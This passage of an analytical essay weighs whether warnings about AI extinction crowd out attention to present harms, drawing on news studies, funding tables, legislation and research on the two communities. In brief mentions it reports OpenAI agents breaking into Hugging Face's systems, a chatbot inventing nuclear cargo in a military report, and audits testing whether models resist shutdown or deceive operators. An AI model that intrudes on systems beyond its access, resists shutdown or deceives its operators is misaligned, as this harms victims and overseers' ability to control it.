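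*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), a second study by the same researchers, covers 12,385 articles from six countries. It gives no separate figure for extinction. The nearest category, safety failures and limitations of AI systems, appeared in 20% of American articles, about the same share as discrimination and toxic content, but it also includes shortcomings such as weak chatbot guardrails. Left-leaning American outlets tended to write about such shortcomings, while right-leaning ones wrote more about loss of control and extinction. The two studies use the same news database and cover the same months, so they don't independently confirm each other.

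Both end nearly two years before Coxon's post, and a share averaged over almost three years would not reveal a few weeks in which stories about extinction displaced other AI stories from the front page. Funders have since taken more interest in newsrooms. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, October 2026) reported that a non-profit close to the AI safety movement was paying for coverage of AI. The Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI, received $500,000 that year from a coalition of foundations that mainly funds work on present harms. If this kind of funding changes what editors commission, coverage of extinction could increase even if readers remain just as interested in topics such as hiring software.

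### Where the money goes

The gap in philanthropy is much wider than the gap in news coverage, and in the opposite direction. The largest funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Its figures below come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* and cover technical safety research, security and efforts to bring people into the field. The figures for present harms come from Ford Foundation's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* and *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*, and from MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*.

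| Money | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $168 million | 2024 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | $351 million | 2025 |
| Coefficient Giving, AI safety | over $1 billion, expected | 2026 |
| Ten philanthropies, AI in the public interest | over $200 million | pledged November 2023 |
| Humanity AI, ten foundations | $500 million | five years from 2025 |
| Humanity AI, first grants from its shared fund | $8 million | 2026 |

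Humanity AI's pledge amounts to $100 million a year, a tenth of what one donor organization expects to spend on AI safety in 2026. In August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, more than the total that Loi and colleagues had objected to a year earlier. Humanity AI's first grants included $500,000 each for DAIR and the AI Now Institute, both critics of the industry. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant was $160 million for a new research organization called Resolution.

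Other donors widen the gap. The estimates for 2026 in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $1.8 billion across the field, although some of that money passes from one funder to another and is counted twice. Spending on present harms is harder to total because unions, universities, civil rights groups and public regulators work on discrimination or workplace surveillance without calling it AI philanthropy. "AI safety" also covers more than extinction risk, since the OpenAI Foundation's spending under that heading includes work on AI's effects on young people.

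But even an accurate ratio of ten to one would not show diversion unless the same donors would otherwise have paid for work on present harms from AI. Coefficient Giving gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced that the two organizations would give $4.5 billion from 2026 to 2028 to global health programs that the charity evaluator GiveWell recommends, including $2 billion for malaria. If these donors stopped worrying about extinction, they would probably spend the money on more malaria nets.

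Diversion is more plausible when a donor has decided to spend on AI but has not chosen which problem to fund. For example, Loi and colleagues say that research on existential risk can use up money for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, leaving too little for harms such as emotional manipulation by chatbots. Researchers could check this by going through a single funder's grants and rejected applications, but nobody appears to have done so.

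Comparing funding may also miss competition for researchers. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work, and encourages the organizations it supports to consider higher salaries to compete for talent. A researcher who would have audited hiring software might therefore take a better-paid job studying rogue AI systems, and the audits would not happen even though their budget was unchanged. Coefficient Giving's account suggests that higher pay draws people to such jobs, but not how many, or whether they come from fairness research rather than from AI companies.

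The critics could also object to the source of the next wave of money. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, put that wave at $40 billion a year and wrote that it depended on two stock market listings. Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that several existing funders also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. People who grew rich from AI would then decide which of its dangers deserve money. That is a reasonable objection to how philanthropy works, but it would still apply if these donors funded only schools and did nothing to prevent extinction.

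### Summits, laws and elections

The AI safety summit that the British government held in November 2023 is the best example of a crowded agenda. Three of its four roundtables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while the fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. Attention at the summit was close to zero-sum because a two-day meeting can hold only a limited number of sessions.

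The organizers said that they did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or lost jobs, and that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with them. This is reasonable to a point, because a rogue AI system would be a problem for every country, whereas a country can write its own rules on hiring software. But the defence works only if those bodies and governments then deal with these harms.

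In the United States, the Biden administration's executive order, issued a few days before the summit, covered many present harms. Buolamwini, who had warned that talk of existential harm would shift legislative attention, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills that year on workers' rights, deepfakes, electoral interference and transparency. But bills are easy to introduce, and Congress passed hardly any of these.

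Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025, ending its protections against bias along with its provisions on dangerous models. He disliked the order's whole approach, and revoking it did far more harm to its measures on present harms than any influence extinction talk may have had on its drafting.

California's record on AI legislation changes from year to year. In 2024, Newsom signed bills on present harms and vetoed the main bill on catastrophic risk. In 2025, he signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires the largest developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents. He then vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have limited employers' use of software to discipline and fire workers. In the same weeks, he signed a law requiring safeguards on companion chatbots,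 especially for minors and users who talk of suicide. It took effect in January 2026, as did the law on frontier models. Because he signed the chatbot law too, the other two decisions are weaker evidence that concern about catastrophic risk crowded out action on present harms. His stated objection to the workplace bill was also unrelated to extinction risk: he said it would burden businesses using even innocuous tools.

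Lawmakers face stronger pressure from people who want no AI law at all. The political group Leading the Future started with more than $100 million from investors and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to discourage regulation. By October 2026 it was struggling and groups favoring AI safety were gaining ground, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). In the same week, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, claiming that ChatGPT harms minors. A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting and commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models. Critics may point out that the federal government took up speculative dangers and left the protection of minors to the states, but neither effort appears to have stopped the other.

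The November 2026 midterm elections came less than two months after the second wave of warnings, so they offer a rough test of whether extinction talk sets the political agenda. Before the campaign, *AI Is Shaping Up to Be America's Next Political Fault Line* (Urwin, 2026) listed voters' fears as job losses, energy bills and privacy. In October, while the warnings were still in the news, an election briefing from the law firm WilmerHale, *Data Centers and the 2026 Midterms* (2026), dealt with the cost of supplying data centers with electricity.

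After the vote, WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicted more congressional oversight. The firm advised AI companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check them against what they tell Congress and regulators. This advice counts against the claim that such promises let companies escape the law, since lawyers who advise on AI evidently worry that the promises could be used against the companies.

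Electricity costs therefore remained an election issue through weeks of headlines about extinction, though we cannot know whether candidates would have said more about them without those headlines. The three fears that Urwin listed in March, six months before the second wave of warnings, did not include the discrimination that Buolamwini and Gebru spent years documenting. If attention has moved away from biased software, concern about electricity prices may be as much a reason as concern about extinction.

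## Attempts to join the two concerns

Loi and colleagues doubt that people who put extinction first and people who put basic rights first can have a productive discussion. Others have tried to bring the two sides together, some by arguing that present harms could lead to an existential catastrophe, and others by looking for laws that both sides could support for different reasons.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

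The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways in which AI could ruin humanity's prospects. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, as when a superintelligent system takes over. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken institutions over the years until some shock causes a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Her example is set in 2040 and runs roughly as follows:

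1. Companies have automated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments have failed to support the people who lost them.
2. Fake recordings and personalized propaganda are so common that people no longer know which news or officials to trust.
3. Governments watch their citizens more closely, which erodes trust further.
4. Attackers use AI to shut down power grids on three continents at once.
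5. Financial markets, already unstable, crash, and people riot.
6. Governments cannot coordinate a response, partly because so few people believe them, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks begin to fail.
7. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

No step requires a superintelligence, and the first three would be bad even if the attack never happened. If Kasirzadeh is right, a regulator who cares only about extinction still has a reason to work on surveillance and disinformation now.

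Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would be permanent, and the world recovered from Covid-19. She also leaves open how to calculate the probability of such a chain of events. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is fairly likely could accept that the chain is possible and still spend nearly all their time working to prevent takeovers.

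Kasirzadeh's argument answers Hinton's remark that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own, which Kasirzadeh cites as an example of the separation she rejects. But it may not satisfy critics who object to judging harms by their connection to extinction. A biased program that marks down a woman's job application does little to make a power grid failure more likely. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that not all social risks have existential implications, so a regulator who ranked harms by their contribution to collapse might put this one near the bottom. Hanna and Bender could fairly reply that the woman deserves a remedy even if civilization is in no danger.

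The AI Now Institute objects on different grounds that predictions of doom and of utopia both treat society as passive in the face of an inevitable transformation. It wants people to fight over who controls AI. Kasirzadeh's scenario is less open to this objection than most because it depends so much on human choices, such as companies resisting the taxes that would have paid for a basic income.

### How rarely the two communities work together

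*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists the grievances on each side. People in the ethics community complain that safety researchers put numbers on catastrophes without evidence, come from a narrow social background and disregard the expertise of people who study present harms. Safety researchers complain that their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without good arguments and call worry about it a fetish or a religion. Some safety researchers think working only on present harms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

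Bristow and colleagues consider the division into two camps false. Both groups distrust technology companies, want stronger regulation and support many of the same proposals. But Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to disagreement over how likely AI is to escape human control, which even affects whether people believe the other side is acting in good faith. The two groups also have different values. Ethics researchers give priority to people who already carry the heaviest burdens rather than to the greatest total benefit.

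Bristow and colleagues have some hope that "surprising validators", people whose views cut across the usual groups, can help each side understand the other. Alex Turner, the safety researcher who left Google DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, may be one. In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Bálint Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh look to older fields such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, where safety has long meant preventing ordinary accidents as well as disasters.

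Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the two communities write papers together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. Only 9.5% matched keywords from both lists and so counted as mixed.

Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two of these papers, linking any two who had written one together. In 83.1% of the links, both authors belonged to the same camp. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the figure rose to 90.7%, which suggests that much of the contact between the camps depends on this small group.

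The 83.1% figure is hard to interpret because 51% of the authors in the network had mixed records. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of links involving a safety author stay within safety, and 68.2% of those involving an ethics author stay within ethics. These three percentages are consistent only if about 47 of every 100 links join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the camps. That leaves no links for mixed authors, so the calculation must have either excluded them or assigned each of them to a camp. If authors had chosen partners without regard to camp, about 51 of every 100 links would have stayed within one. The reported share is much higher, so the divide is real, but about half of the people who publish repeatedly in this area have touched on both subjects, even if only through a keyword or two.

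Roytburg and Miller suggest that the distraction argument is one reason for the gap between the two fields, but they don't test this. The gap may instead exist simply because researchers write papers with colleagues who work nearby. Roytburg and Miller also count work on security and model reliability as safety research, though much of it has little to do with extinction. They propose shared conferences and research programs on subjects where the two fields already overlap. For instance, a tool that shows why a model rejected a job applicant might also help show whether the model is deceiving its operators.

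### Agreeing on laws without agreeing on reasons

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that near-term and long-term concerns about AI overlap enough for the people who hold them to cooperate. In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two groups agree on particular policies without having to agree on the reasons for them. They called this an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein.

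Whistleblower protection is probably the easiest policy to agree on. Google fired Gebru over a paper on present harms, and OpenAI staff complained that agreements kept them from reporting safety risks, so one law could protect people on both sides.

Liability is harder to apply to both concerns. Damages may deter a company from selling biased hiring software and would compensate the applicants it harmed, but nobody could sue after an extinction. People who worry about extinction therefore tend to want companies to need official approval before releasing dangerous systems. A duty to report incidents also suits one concern better than the other. OpenAI would have had to report the break-in at Hugging Face under almost any definition of an incident, whereas an employer may never notice that its software gives women lower scores.

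Both sides can also call for independent audits, but they would want auditors to do very different work:

| | Audit of hiring software | Audit of an advanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Unequal treatment of similar applicants | Ability to resist shutdown or carry out cyberattacks |
| Evidence | Records of real decisions | Tests of what the model can do |
| Timing | Mostly after employers start using it | Before release, and perhaps during training |
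| Publication | Full results, so that applicants can sue | Some results secret, so that attackers cannot use them |
| Remedy | Corrected software and compensation | No release until the developer removes the danger |

An auditor who finds that a hiring program shortlists 30% of qualified men and 18% of equally qualified women has learned nothing about whether a new model can break into a bank's computer systems. If the law creates one audit office with ten employees, the two sides will again compete, this time over what those employees work on. They would still agree that auditors need legal access to the systems and that companies should pay a penalty for misleading auditors.

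### The plan to ban superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that follows the right-hand column of the table and goes much further. According to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It would also ban any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion is broad enough that lawyers could argue it covers some models already on sale.

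The bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new cabinet-level agency has rules in place. The agency would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, oversee their removal and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. None of the duties in the summary concerns biased decisions, surveillance at work or the treatment of data workers.

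Two leading progressives wrote a major AI bill and apparently left hiring software alone, which is what we would expect if the distraction argument were right. But the bill fits poorly with the claim that extinction talk serves AI companies, because it would forbid what the largest of them are trying to build. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies had endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. He thought it unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans then controlled.

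Supporters also presented the bill as a check on corporate power. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) included the line "we cannot let a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules". *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) had raised the same worry, warning that the rules industry leaders proposed against rogue AI would "further cement their power". An outright ban would not have that effect, but a costly approval process for less advanced systems might.

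Writers on the American left had begun arguing about extinction before Sanders and Casar published the bill. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips argued that the danger should be taken seriously. He granted that earlier predictions of doom had come to nothing, including the fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole, but pointed out that the story of the boy who cried wolf doesn't teach that there are no wolves. He also noted that many of those giving warnings have no stake in the industry. One is Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, who has warned about risks to banking systems. Bailey's warning supports Phillips's broader point that advanced AI is dangerous, but it isn't evidence that AI could kill everyone.

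Seymour had taken the opposite view in Jacobin a day earlier, arguing that a large language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat and so cannot plan to get rid of us. If he is right, Sanders and Casar want to ban something that doesn't exist. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems whether or not they had goals in Seymour's sense, and a victim of such an attack would have little reason to care which was true.

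In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), published the day after the bill, Branko Marcetic accepted that a future superintelligence is worth worrying about but found the debate largely beside the point, because AI is already doing immense harm. His best example comes from a CNN report. In the spring of 2026, a US military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship, and the chatbot invented a cargo of nuclear weapons components. American forces prepared to board the ship, and planes had taken off before officials discovered the error.

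Marcetic uses the incident to show that a flawed system can be more dangerous today than a brilliant one might be later. The incident also supports Kasirzadeh's argument, because an analyst who trusts an unreliable chatbot might be enough to start a war between the United States and China, and that war could turn nuclear.

Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* asks why ruthless private companies should have so much power over the future, whether or not AI causes our extinction. Garrison Lovely looks for similar common ground in his book *Obsolete*. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he thinks everyone should be able to agree that a tiny group of people is trying to make the rest of us obsolete. He also notes odd alliances over AI, such as Elon Musk siding with the Service Employees International Union against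 Nancy Pelosi and the investor Marc Andreessen.

Corporate power is promising common ground because people can object to it without agreeing on the odds of extinction. They may still disagree about what to do with the companies. Someone worried mainly about monopoly might want to break a large AI laboratory into five, while someone worried mainly about extinction might fear that the five would race each other, and prefer to keep one under close supervision.

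### Using present harms to win support

A November 2025 message test by Trippenbach and colleagues gives people who fear extinction a practical reason to talk about present harms. Among the 1,063 respondents, messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The four researchers write as members of the AI safety community and believe that extinction is a real risk.

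The researchers suggest that messages about extinction did poorly because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to care about dangers unlike any they have experienced. They also say that searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until stories about suicides linked to chatbots appeared in August 2025. The test took place before Coxon's post reached an audience of millions, so messages about extinction might do better now. But if they really are this weak, it is harder to believe that they crowd out other concerns.

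Trippenbach and colleagues openly recommend building support around everyday concerns to create "policy demand" for measures that reduce AI risks in general. Whether this reconciles the two concerns or exploits one for the other depends on which measures the campaign then pursues. A father who joins after reading about a teenager's suicide presumably wants safeguards on chatbots. The campaign helps him if it wins those safeguards along with limits on advanced AI, but if it uses his support only to limit future models, his child is no safer. One test would be whether the campaigners spend money on a chatbot law that does nothing about extinction.

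Some of their reasoning suggests exploiting present harms. They consider vivid stories of such harms useful for raising AI's political profile "regardless of how common they may be", which is a good way to get attention but a poor way to decide which harms matter most. They also say that bias, like extinction, can seem remote from daily life. A campaign that followed their advice would probably talk about jobs and children and say little about discrimination.
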